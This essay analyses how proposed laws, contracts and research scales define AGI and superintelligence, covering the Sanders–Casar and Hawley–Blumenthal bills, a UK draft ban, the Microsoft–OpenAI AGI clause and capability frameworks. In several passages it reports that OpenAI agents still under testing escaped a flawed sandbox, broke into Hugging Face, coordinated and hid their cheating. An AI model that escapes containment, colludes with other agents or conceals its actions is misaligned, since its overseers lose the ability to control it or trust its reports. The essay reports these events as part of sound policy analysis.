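The first part of the definition covers AI systems whose mental abilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on the day the sponsors announced the bill, is a good test case.

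The phrase about easy modification lets a prosecutor count abilities that the model shows only with help. Astra, for example, scored much higher on ARC Prize's games with a better harness. Its developer could argue that adding software around a model does not modify the model, but this part of the definition covers an "artificial intelligence system", which can reasonably include the harness. A definition that excluded the harness would be easy to evade.

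"Match or exceed" means that equality is enough, so Ben Goertzel's complaint that Astra did nothing he could not do alone would support the prosecution's case, at least for the tasks he had in mind. The summary does not specify whether "human" means a typical adult, a graduate or the best specialist in each field. Astra is far ahead of a typical adult in advanced mathematics and cybersecurity, but whether it matches specialists is less clear.

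The remaining phrase is "a broad range". Astra's weaker results in computer use and automation are real gaps that its developer could cite. They would matter under a definition that required nearly all tasks, or even most, but they matter much less here because a range can be broad without covering every task. If the words have their ordinary meaning and the comparison is with a typical adult, Astra probably meets the first part of the definition. If it does, a ban on superintelligence would apply to a product that people can already buy.

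The first limb resembles the common definitions of AGI much more than those of superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues require AGI to cover most cognitive tasks, and METR requires the great majority, so the limb's "a broad range" is weaker than either. Theorists since Good have distinguished superintelligence by a wide margin over people and near-complete coverage of what they can do, and the limb requires neither. The sponsors' own publicity is closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders' office about systems that "surpass human intelligence", which excludes systems that only match it.

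The sponsors could defend the wording in two ways. First, they could say that "human" means an expert in each field. No single person is an expert in everything, and Genewein and colleagues accept that a system that matched human experts but did not exceed them across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, between their AGI and their full superintelligence. The first part of the definition would then describe something close to this, but the bill should specify experts. Second, they could argue that a ban has to take effect early, because a machine that already outclassed every research institute might be impossible to destroy. This is a good reason for a low threshold, but it would be more candid to call the result a ban on AGI. Voters and legislators who want to stop machines from far surpassing humanity may not want to outlaw machines that equal a typical person.

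The second part applies to systems that can "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government. It is based on the harm people fear and doesn't require a comparison with human minds. It could cover a system that was extremely good at cyberattacks and persuasion but poor at most other things, and it would exclude one that was brilliant at mathematics but could not act in the world.

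Astra almost certainly could not disempower humanity, although nobody can run the decisive test. OpenAI rated its cybersecurity abilities "critical", but these are at most one of the abilities it would need. The agents in the Hugging Face incident showed others, according to Axios, by coordinating with each other and trying to hide it, but breaking into one company is much less than taking power from everyone. Whether a model could do that also depends on things outside the model, such as how many copies are running, what they have access to and how well governments defend themselves. "Undermining" a government is also less clearly defined than overthrowing one, since a large disinformation campaign or a damaging leak might be said to undermine it. A court could require the undermining to be serious enough to disempower humanity, which seems to be what the sentence intends, but a prosecutor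 could argue otherwise.

The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. These are specific abilities, and the first resembles the condition in Karnofsky's worked example, though it doesn't specify how much help counts. The ability to deceive is far too broad a criterion, because almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie when asked, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident hid their cheating without being asked. Self-modification could mean retraining one's own weights or just editing a file of saved instructions. The earlier summary described a milder approach to some dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, in which the new agency would supervise their removal.

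Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and expressed hope for medical breakthroughs. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Some of the first limb's wording appears in an older bill. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) a year earlier. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit, all of three characteristics:

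1. It can enable a device or software to work autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
2. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, including decision-making, learning and adaptive behaviour.
3. It can potentially modify or enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly escape human control, which poses substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity.

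The Sanders–Casar limb is essentially the second characteristic alone, with "most" weakened to "a broad range". Under the older bill, a system that matched people at most tasks would not count unless it could also work independently and change itself. Astra's developer would therefore have more grounds to dispute that the system qualifies. It could cite the gaps in computer use to contest "most" and, if the model's weights stayed fixed after training, point to the bill's explicit mention of learning. The third characteristic would be the hardest to settle, because "potentially" and "could plausibly" require little proof while "unprecedented risks to humanity" requires a great deal.

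| Definition | Which humans? | How well? | How broadly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | The cleverest person | Far surpasses | All intellectual activities |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Humans in general | Greatly exceeds | Virtually all domains |
| AGI (Genewein and colleagues) | The median person | Roughly equals | Most cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence (Genewein and colleagues) | Tens of thousands of experts | Reliably outperforms, and faster | Virtually all tasks |
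| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Not specified | Matches or exceeds | Most domains or tasks, plus autonomy and self-modification |
| Sanders–Casar bill, first limb | Not specified | Matches or exceeds | A broad range of domains or tasks |
| White House order | No comparison | No comparison | Any AI |

Even the stricter Hawley–Blumenthal wording is closer to AGI than to Bostrom's superintelligence, because a system only has to match people to meet it. This matters less than it would in a ban, because none of the bill's obligations depend on that wording. They apply to anyone who develops an "advanced artificial intelligence system", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the figure in the European Union's AI Act. A company can therefore tell from its training plans whether the law would apply to it. These developers would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme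 and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Deploying a system without complying would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

The bill treats superintelligence as a subject for study. The programme would help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach it, and would prepare options, including nationalisation, for preventing or managing it if it seemed likely to arise. A vague term does little harm in instructions to researchers, who can report that the answer depends on how the term is interpreted. The bill also defines "loss of control" broadly, to include any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions. An ordinary software bug would qualify, but this does little harm because the consequence is that testers collect data on it.

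The bill also lets the energy secretary propose a new definition of an advanced system, which takes effect only if Congress approves it by a joint resolution that becomes law. This keeps officials or companies from quietly weakening the threshold, but it could also leave an outdated figure in place for years while developers learn to do more with less computation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

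The bill defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool", which may not cover collective superintelligence. A thousand cooperating copies of a model are arguably not one particular system, and a collective might also include models from several companies. The bill's definition of superintelligence avoids this problem by referring to "artificial intelligence" in general. However, the testing programme evaluates individual systems, so it could miss a superintelligent collective whose members are each unremarkable.

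### The British bill

The British proposal would prohibit more than the American one. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft by a campaign group that warns of human extinction, would ban the "development, deployment, and operation" of superintelligent systems. The Sanders–Casar summary mentions only development and deployment. Including operation is useful because it covers someone who runs a system that another party has built and released.

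The draft's first stated purpose is to prevent the development of superintelligence within the United Kingdom. To do this, officials would need to recognise a dangerous project before the system is finished, from its plans, its computing resources or the abilities of its early versions. A second purpose is monitoring and restriction, and the bill would create powers for both. It combines the inspection in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill with the prohibition in the Sanders–Casar bill.

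Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law because Parliament gives it so little time. The government does not back Sobel's bill. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often use private members' bills to raise awareness of an issue.

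## Why AGI and superintelligence make poor triggers, and the replies

Microsoft and OpenAI used AGI as a trigger in a very large contract, then dropped the clause in April 2026. Most of the objections critics raise against such triggers had come up during the clause's history.

### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would raise money for computing power by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The only public definition of AGI for this purpose was in OpenAI's charter, which defined it as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, public reports indicate that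 OpenAI would make the initial decision on whether AGI had arrived, and therefore on whether Microsoft lost those rights.

In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a more concrete definition of AGI in 2023. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. According to documents OpenAI gave investors, this was about $100 billion. The definition is an odd description of machine intelligence, but it makes sense as a commercial term because Microsoft would lose access only once OpenAI could pay its early investors in full. The two sides could still have disagreed about whether OpenAI had met it, since the ability to generate profits has to be forecast and can't be audited like past profits.

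The companies signed a new agreement in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Verification would end the revenue-sharing arrangement and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though the research rights would expire in 2030 regardless. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI.

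Besides the AGI clause, the agreement included fixed dates, compute thresholds and capability criteria. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before any declaration of AGI, compute thresholds would apply to its models. OpenAI could release the weights of models that met certain capability criteria. The companies announced a panel of experts only for the AGI condition.

On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly stated that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. The contract was private, so outsiders could not check the definition. Two months later, the companies replaced the AGI trigger with dates, as announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* (Microsoft, 2026) and a matching OpenAI announcement (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a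 total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft would keep its licence through 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive.

Neither company said that the AGI clause had proved unworkable. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report by The Information that the renegotiation began because OpenAI planned to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared might breach their contract. The clause's removal is therefore weak evidence that the trigger had failed. But the companies had already changed who would decide whether AGI had been reached, and in the renegotiation they replaced the trigger with dates, which require no interpretation.

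Four months later, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed the press briefing with the words quoted in the title of Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, according to a report quoted by Siegler. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have sent the question to the panel, with the revenue share and the research rights at stake, but by September 2026 Brockman could use the term without triggering that review.

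The claim had no regulatory effect either. Constantin pointed out that the American pre-release review was voluntary and that Europe had no such check. OpenAI slowed the launch to add safety tests, but Axios reports that this was because Astra's cybersecurity abilities might reach the company's "critical" threshold.

### One word, several meanings

Critics most often object that people mean different things by AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* turns this complaint into a method for judging definitions. It grades each one low, partial or high on five criteria:

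- whether competent people could agree on the result of a test
- whether the definition requires breadth across very different fields, which nobody can quietly change after seeing a system's results
- whether it is explicit about autonomy (requiring it and not requiring it are equally acceptable, but silence is not)
- whether it specifies what a system has to match, such as the median adult or an expert
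- whether the same rule gives comparable results over time

| Definition | Testable | Broad | Explicit on autonomy | Clear standard | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds humans at most mental tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI (Google DeepMind) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
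| Breadth of a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficiency in learning new skills (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The everyday meaning of AGI, in the first row, does worst. A company that uses it can choose the tasks, and the humans to compare with, after seeing what its model does well. No definition scores high on stability, which is a serious weakness for a trigger that may be in a statute for years before any system meets it. Chollet's definition scores lower on stability because ARC Prize made the second version of its benchmark much harder than the first, so scores on the two can't be compared directly.

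The paper then applies the definitions to a common argument, that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the everyday definition could support the claim. The definitions based on breadth and learning did not support it, and Levels of AGI placed the systems at a lower level. The economic definition gave no clear answer because data were lacking on how much labour AI had replaced.

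That evidence is now old, and one author chose the definitions and did all the grading, so another grader might fill in the table differently. Grading newer models would change some of the verdicts but would not necessarily make them agree, because the definitions measure different things.

Defenders reply that courts routinely interpret vague words. For example, drivers must take "reasonable" care, and judges apply that standard without a formula. Legislators could likewise write "AGI" into a statute and leave the courts to work out the details.

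But "reasonable" is vague in a different way. People who disagree about whether a driver took reasonable care usually share a scale and differ over where the driver's conduct falls on it, whereas people who disagree about AGI may be using different scales, such as wages and learning speed. Courts have also refined "reasonable" over many cases, most of them small, but the first dispute about an AGI trigger might be the only one that matters.

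*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, adds that society can absorb mistakes in ordinary law, even one as grave as a court confusing murder with manslaughter. The post also compares an AGI ban to tax law, where multinationals with good lawyers stay just inside the rules and, it suggests, might still get away with 80 percent of what the law was meant to stop. That figure is a guess, but the comparison is fair because AI developers can afford equally good lawyers.

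A legislature can avoid much of this trouble by writing one definition into the law. The objection is therefore decisive when "AGI" is left undefined, but weaker once the law defines it. A written definition can still easily miss a term's usual meaning, as the American bills on superintelligence show.

### No day of arrival

In their AI Snake Oil essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI will have no unmistakable moment of arrival like the explosion of the Manhattan Project's first bomb. They imagine a much more competent version of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025 that could search the web and use tools while reasoning. The imagined version would be superhuman at chess, because it could download a chess program, and it would plausibly meet some definitions of AGI. Yet it could not learn new skills from experience without further training, and it would probably fail badly at many ordinary tasks.

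People who think that AGI has arrived, or nearly has, also disagree about the date. The economist Tyler Cowen thought o3 was AGI. Before Astra's release, OpenAI's president, Brockman, told the newsletter Stratechery that most people's threshold might fall at the previous model, at Astra or at the next one, according to 卜, in *OpenAI总裁*, a Chinese report on the interview. At the launch, he predicted that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time", as Gizmodo reports. A duty that begins with AGI needs a more precise starting date than that, and Brockman could not say which model crossed the threshold.

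The law often has to draw lines across gradual change. Children mature slowly and unevenly, but many countries make them legal adults at 18. This rule is useful because it is clear. If it depended on agreement about what counts as maturity, it might never take effect.

Arms control also uses bright lines. The LessWrong post lists 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. It overstates their legal force, since the weights are guides for nuclear inspectors and the missile figures come from an informal export agreement. But these thresholds still let officials with different views of nuclear danger agree on what to look for.

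These examples show that a trigger doesn't need a natural boundary, but they work because each uses a quantity that officials can measure. Everyone has one age, and a birth certificate records it. An AI system has many abilities that improve at different rates, so a legislator who wants a single line has to choose tests and decide how much each counts, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with their ten domains. The law would then depend on the resulting score, and the word "AGI" would add no more to it than "mature" adds to a law that sets the age of adulthood at 18.

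A combined score can also hide the ability that matters. A model with a mediocre total might be outstanding at finding flaws in software, so a threshold based on the total would be a poor way to protect a power station from it.

### Who gets to declare it

Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI companies to have enormous incentives to declare some system AGI. The companies had loudly promised AGI, part of their market value might depend on that promise, and a reputation for leading the field helps attract customers and staff. A company can also choose the evidence for its declaration. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reported that OpenAI's launch materials left out GDPval, the company's own benchmark of economically valuable work. The omission doesn't discredit Astra's other results, but GDPval was the test most relevant to the AGI claim, because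 OpenAI's charter defines AGI by such work.

OpenAI stood to gain by declaring AGI under the 2019 contract, whereas under a ban every developer would stand to gain by denying that it had reached AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* observes that an economic definition is loose enough for a firm to tell investors that AGI is here and regulators that it is far away.

When a legal decision affects people with money at stake, the usual remedy is to have somebody else decide. Microsoft and OpenAI did this when they added the expert panel. But that panel could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. A similar panel would be less useful in a ban, because a developer that feared the verdict could avoid it by staying silent. A public body would need the power to open an inquiry itself and to demand the evidence.

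Having an interest in the answer also doesn't make the answer wrong, so instead of guessing at motives, the paper recommends recording who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, whether anyone outside can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule. It applies the same questions to the capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies and finds a similar weakness, because the companies write those thresholds too and largely certify them. Replacing "AGI" with a more precise condition would therefore not remove the conflict of interest.

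### Too late, and sometimes too early

A trigger can't prevent harm that happens before it is reached. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, warn that dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion may appear before AGI under any definition. For example, while people argued about whether Astra was AGI, OpenAI had already found that it might be able to discover and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help, so a government that waited for the argument to end would have acted too late.

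An AGI trigger can also fire too early, as it would have under Agüera y Arcas's definition. Breadth of ability and danger don't rise together. A system may become dangerous because of one narrow skill, or become broadly competent without gaining any skill that calls for emergency measures.

Some proposals for a ban try to tie the term directly to the danger by defining AGI as whatever AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. A regulator might in principle find that potential in a system that has not hurt anyone, so the LessWrong post goes too far when it argues that such a rule could operate only after the catastrophe, when nobody would be left to enforce it. But nobody can safely run the test that would settle whether a system has that potential, and the Sanders–Casar bill's clause on disempowering humanity has the same problem.

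The post instead proposes prohibiting the dangerous conditions that come before a disaster. European regulators can fine a company for poor data security even if nobody has broken in. American export law penalises anyone who supplies restricted software without a licence, whatever the supplier intended. For AI, the post suggests looking at a system's ability to copy itself, gather resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically, though only as illustrations. It also warns against copying the list of prohibited practices in the European Union's AI Act, which covers selling and using certain systems but not developing them. The main penalty under that list is a fine, which a rich company might treat as a business expense.

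Legislators could get more warning by setting a lower threshold, as the first part of the Sanders–Casar definition does, but this also puts harmless systems under the same restrictions. That may be acceptable if the consequence is a report to a regulator, but it is much harder to defend for a prison sentence or the destruction of the system.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor's deepest objection applies to every attempt to define a decisive threshold by an AI system's capability alone. They distinguish capability, which is how well a system solves the tasks it is given, from power, which is its ability to change the world around it. Power depends on what people connect the system to and allow it to do.

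They find capability and power mixed together in the description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It includes proving unsolved theorems, which is a capability, alongside ordering materials and directing experiments, which are forms of power because someone has to give the system the means to do them. An AI could know as much as the best medical researcher and still be unable to replace one, because society should not let it run large experiments on people.

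The same distinction explains why they expect no sudden economic shock. Companies have to build products, train staff and reorganise their work before they benefit from a new technology, and electricity and computing took decades to spread. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3 percent. It was revolutionary because the growth continued for decades. A declaration of AGI would therefore give businesses and governments no particular reason to act on that day.

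Sarma and colleagues accept the historical pattern but doubt it will hold for AI. Software can reach users almost instantly over the internet, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A sufficiently capable system might also help companies deploy it faster.

The argument about slow adoption is also much stronger for economic effects than for accidents and crime. Companies may need years to reorganise around a new model, but a criminal with one copy may be able to misuse it within hours. Some harm also happens before release, as when agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face.

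Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this incident supports their distinction. Brockman conceded that the sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment that should have contained the agents, had flaws, so the models' power came partly from a badly built environment. But the models also had to be good enough to find those flaws, and a weaker model would have stayed in the same sandbox. Capability thresholds can identify the systems that need better sandboxes, even if they can't predict exactly what a system will do once it is out.

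Although they don't see AGI as a milestone, they want early warning systems for AI that improves itself without limit. They doubt this will happen but accept that they could be wrong. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture this possibility, since AGI might arrive long before or long after self-improvement.

### The case for plain words

A stronger defence of "AGI" and "superintelligence" than any of these replies is that politics needs words people recognise. Few voters will campaign about a score on a biology benchmark, but many understand the idea of a machine that is far cleverer than any person and may not obey. The LessWrong post harshly criticises vague bans as law, but grants that talk of an AGI ban is useful rhetoric because it gives groups such as ControlAI something to organise around and keeps the risk of extinction on the agenda.

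AI companies use the same language when they want agreement among rivals. On 30 November 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted AI laboratories to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence becomes, with safeguards required before each step up. To carry out such an agreement, the laboratories would have to decide how to measure a step. But they could start talks before deciding that, and requiring them to define every step in advance might prevent the talks from starting.

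*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* allows for this. It grades definitions on whether they can settle disputes, but acknowledges that a definition may have other purposes. A definition meant only to help different groups work together can be vaguer, and one meant to trigger precautions early can be allowed to raise false alarms that would be unacceptable in court.

General terms also guard against dangers nobody has listed. A law that names only biological weapons and cyberattacks does nothing about a threat its drafters didn't foresee, but a requirement to notify the government about any system of unusually broad ability might reveal one.

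A statute can combine a plain word with a technical rule. Parliament or Congress would say that superintelligence must be prevented, then order an agency to define it and keep the definition current. British drink-driving law already works in a similar way, with a minister approving the type of breath-testing machine. An agency can hire specialists and revise a test in months, while a legislature may take years.

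Delegating the definition to an agency would answer much of the complaint about meaning, but legislators would have to draft the law carefully. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges must decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, so Congress would need to expressly give the agency the power to define the term. Congress would also have to state what the definition is for, or the agency would have to settle the same dispute over what AGI means while being lobbied. Once the agency published its tests, those tests would trigger companies' obligations, and the term in the act's title would only explain the law's purpose.

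Plain words are less helpful when officials have to decide quickly. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND wargame about the US government's response to AGI. Players first received intelligence that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company had crossed a performance threshold it claimed was AGI, and wanted direct government support. They discussed what to recommend to the president, with a facilitator playing the national security adviser.

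The players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how each of them defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response that would bypass normal government procedure. Those who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Players also found that they had to judge whether the technical claims were true, and wanted the government to be able to do this quickly.

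Sarma and colleagues later summarised the result more strongly than the original account did, writing that recommendations "varied dramatically" with the definition and the time available. The exercise could not isolate the effect of the definition, because players were not assigned definitions at random. Someone who already favoured confronting China may have adopted a definition that justified it. The finding still counts against the idea that a familiar word is enough to coordinate action, since everyone in the room knew the term "AGI" but could not tell from it what kind of emergency they were in.

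### The words or the threshold?

Some of these objections would apply to any threshold, even a well-drafted one. Suppose a legislature dropped both terms and required developers to notify the government once a system could independently complete a software project lasting several weeks. Sarma and colleagues suggest treating that ability as a sign that planners should revise their assumptions about how soon advanced AI will arrive.

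Most of the confusion about meaning would disappear. Officials would still have to specify which projects count and how often the system must succeed, but they would be arguing about the details of one test instead of choosing among rival ideas of intelligence. They could also date the first pass. A system might still handle one kind of project and fail at another, but this unevenness would no longer leave the whole question open.

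The conflict of interest would be just as strong with a specific capability threshold. A developer that wanted to avoid the duty could test its model half-heartedly or choose unsuitable projects. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection would also apply, since testing software skill does not establish who will have access to the system or what they will connect it to. Anyone who rejects AGI as a trigger for either reason should be equally suspicious of a specific capability threshold, unless it comes with an independent tester and some account of how people will use the system.

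The new threshold would improve timing only for harms that depend on long software projects. It might provide useful warning that AI was about to speed up its own development, but it would provide little information about biological weapons. This is a reason not to rely on any single threshold, whether it is AGI or something much more exact. Sarma and colleagues would base safety and security measures on what systems can do, because a dangerous ability can matter before many people have it. They would wait for measured effects only in areas such as employment.

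## Scales that grade general capability

A yes-or-no definition of AGI is a poor fit for systems with abilities as uneven as GPT-6 Astra's, so researchers have proposed scales. Some have named levels, and others reduce general capability to a single number.

### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed the best-known scale in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They modeled it on the standard levels of driving automation, which let people discuss policy for partly self-driving cars. The scale grades performance (how a system compares with people at a task) separately from generality (the range of tasks on which the system reaches that standard).

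| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator | Online marketplaces where people do small tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
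| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None (this would be superintelligence) |

The percentiles are based only on people who have the skill, so a system's written English is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. To be rated general at a given level, a system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, but physical tasks are optional.

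Rival definitions of AGI correspond to different levels on the same scale. Morris and colleagues put Agüera y Arcas's definition at Level 1 and the one in OpenAI's charter at Level 4, and thought Level 2 best matched many of the others. Two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may therefore agree about what a system can do but have different levels in mind.

Autonomy has its own scale, from a tool that a person fully controls, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to an agent that works alone. Better performance makes the higher levels possible, but people choose which level to use. The same model can be a consultant to a doctor who asks it a question and an agent for a company that leaves it to manage a server overnight.

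Astra probably belongs at Level 2, though it performs well above that level in mathematics. Someone could still argue for Level 1, based on its weaker results in computer use and the requirement to learn new skills. Morris and colleagues called their placements approximate and said unambiguous ones would need a standard set of tasks.

Google DeepMind was still working on those tests in 2026. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that there was no clear framework for measuring progress. Three of them had also worked on the levels, which the paper describes as a first step. In a blog post of the same name, Burnell and Kelly (2026) launched a public hackathon to build the missing evaluations. The levels have hardly changed, except that Level 4, originally "Virtuoso", has a new name.

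### OpenAI's stages and Ngo's time limits

*Four Phases of AGI*, a forum post with its own scale, mentions a leaked internal OpenAI scale of five stages. The stages are chatbots; "reasoners", which solve problems as well as an educated person; agents, which take actions; innovators, which help with invention; and organisations, meaning AI that can do the work of an entire organisation.

Astra is at least an agent. It may also count as an innovator because it supported the Navier–Stokes work, and the word "help" is broad. Systems may not reach the stages in order. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were coordinating their work, which is a rudimentary form of organisation, but they had not invented anything notable.

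The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each one. A one-minute AGI would have to beat them at tasks like answering questions about a short text, and a one-month AGI at tasks like writing a large application. METR's time horizon is a related idea that can be measured.

Ngo's scale has no top and no awkward jump between levels, but it gets harder to test as t grows. To confirm a one-year AGI, examiners would have to pay experts in dozens of fields for a year, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. Astra is very likely a one-minute AGI, because few experts can write a competent page or a working program in a minute. Determining whether it is a one-day or one-month AGI would require comparing it with experts across most kinds of cognitive work, and a few software benchmarks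 don't cover that range.

### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

The physicist Anthony Aguirre objects to the idea of a "human level" because people differ enormously at any given task, and a machine can be far above them at one task and far below at another. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) instead treats AGI as a combination of autonomy (acting independently), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at tasks). He argues that only humans currently combine all three at a high level, and that the most acute risks come from machines that do the same.

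The proposal gives companies a reason to leave out one of the three properties. Developers of systems strong in all three would face strict liability, which means paying for harm without proof of fault, and in some cases personal criminal liability. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, so it would stay under existing rules. A weak but trustworthy personal assistant would also qualify for ordinary liability.

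*Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, uses the three properties to define risk tiers. It compares these tiers to the American classification of drugs and to Anthropic's safety levels. A system's tier is the number of properties in which it is strong, with a separate top tier based on computation.

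| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approval of a study showing that the risk of major harm is below a set level |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Mathematical proof that the system meets its specifications, including a kill switch nobody can remove |
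| 4 | More than 10^27 operations in training, or 10^20 a second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

In early 2025 the Future of Life Institute put GPT-3 and AlphaFold in Tier 1, and OpenAI's o3 in Tier 2. Astra looks like Tier 3. It is plainly general and matches experts in many fields. A system has strong autonomy if it can perform many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much oversight. Financial trading bots meet that standard, so Astra should too. OpenAI would then need a formal proof that Astra will never resist being turned off. Nobody knows how to prove that about a large neural network, so in practice Tier 3 is a ban. The tier's designers may want that, but it makes the ban depend heavily on how "strong" is interpreted.

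More seriously, counting properties treats them as interchangeable. A program that designs dangerous viruses better than any biologist, but does nothing else and acts only when asked, would be strong in intelligence alone. It would fall in Tier 1 with GPT-3, and its developer could train it without telling anyone. Autonomy and breadth matter a lot to the risk of losing control of a machine, so Aguirre's argument fits that risk better than it fits misuse, where a human criminal can supply both.

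### The Autonomous AI Scale

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, tries to replace words like "strong" with numbers. The original Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by the energy they can use. Chojecki's scale has ten axes: autonomy, generality, planning, memory, tool use, self-revision, coordination, physical action, accuracy about the world, and economic output. Testers convert each raw result to a score between 0 and 1. For example, 0 might be the level of a well-tuned single model and 1 the level of an expert team.

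The levels run from fixed automation (AAI-0) to superintelligence (AAI-5). To reach AAI-3, which Chojecki calls "baby AGI", a system needs at least 0.75 for autonomy, 0.7 for planning and 0.5 for generality, among other scores. AAI-4, full AGI, requires 0.9 for all three. Some levels also require tests over time. At AAI-2, a system must improve itself in at least one area for seven days in a row. It must also keep at least 80 percent of its overall score for a week while websites and software libraries change around it and nobody repairs it. At AAI-3, it must also find and install a new kind of tool that improves its performance. Testers then remove the tool to check that the gain disappears.

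The overall score is a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the axis scores together and takes a root. One very low score therefore pulls the total down, and a zero on any axis with nonzero weight makes the total zero. Systems at AAI-0 and AAI-1 score zero for self-revision by definition, so they all get an overall score of zero, whether they are payroll scripts or capable assistants.

Astra would probably pass the gates for AAI-1, which require moderate autonomy on bounded tasks and reasonable success with at least three tools. Whether it reaches AAI-2 depends on a week of self-improvement data from a benchmark that Chojecki described but left for later papers to build. Whoever runs the test also chooses what 0 and 1 stand for, so a 0.7 in planning could mean quite different abilities under two examiners.

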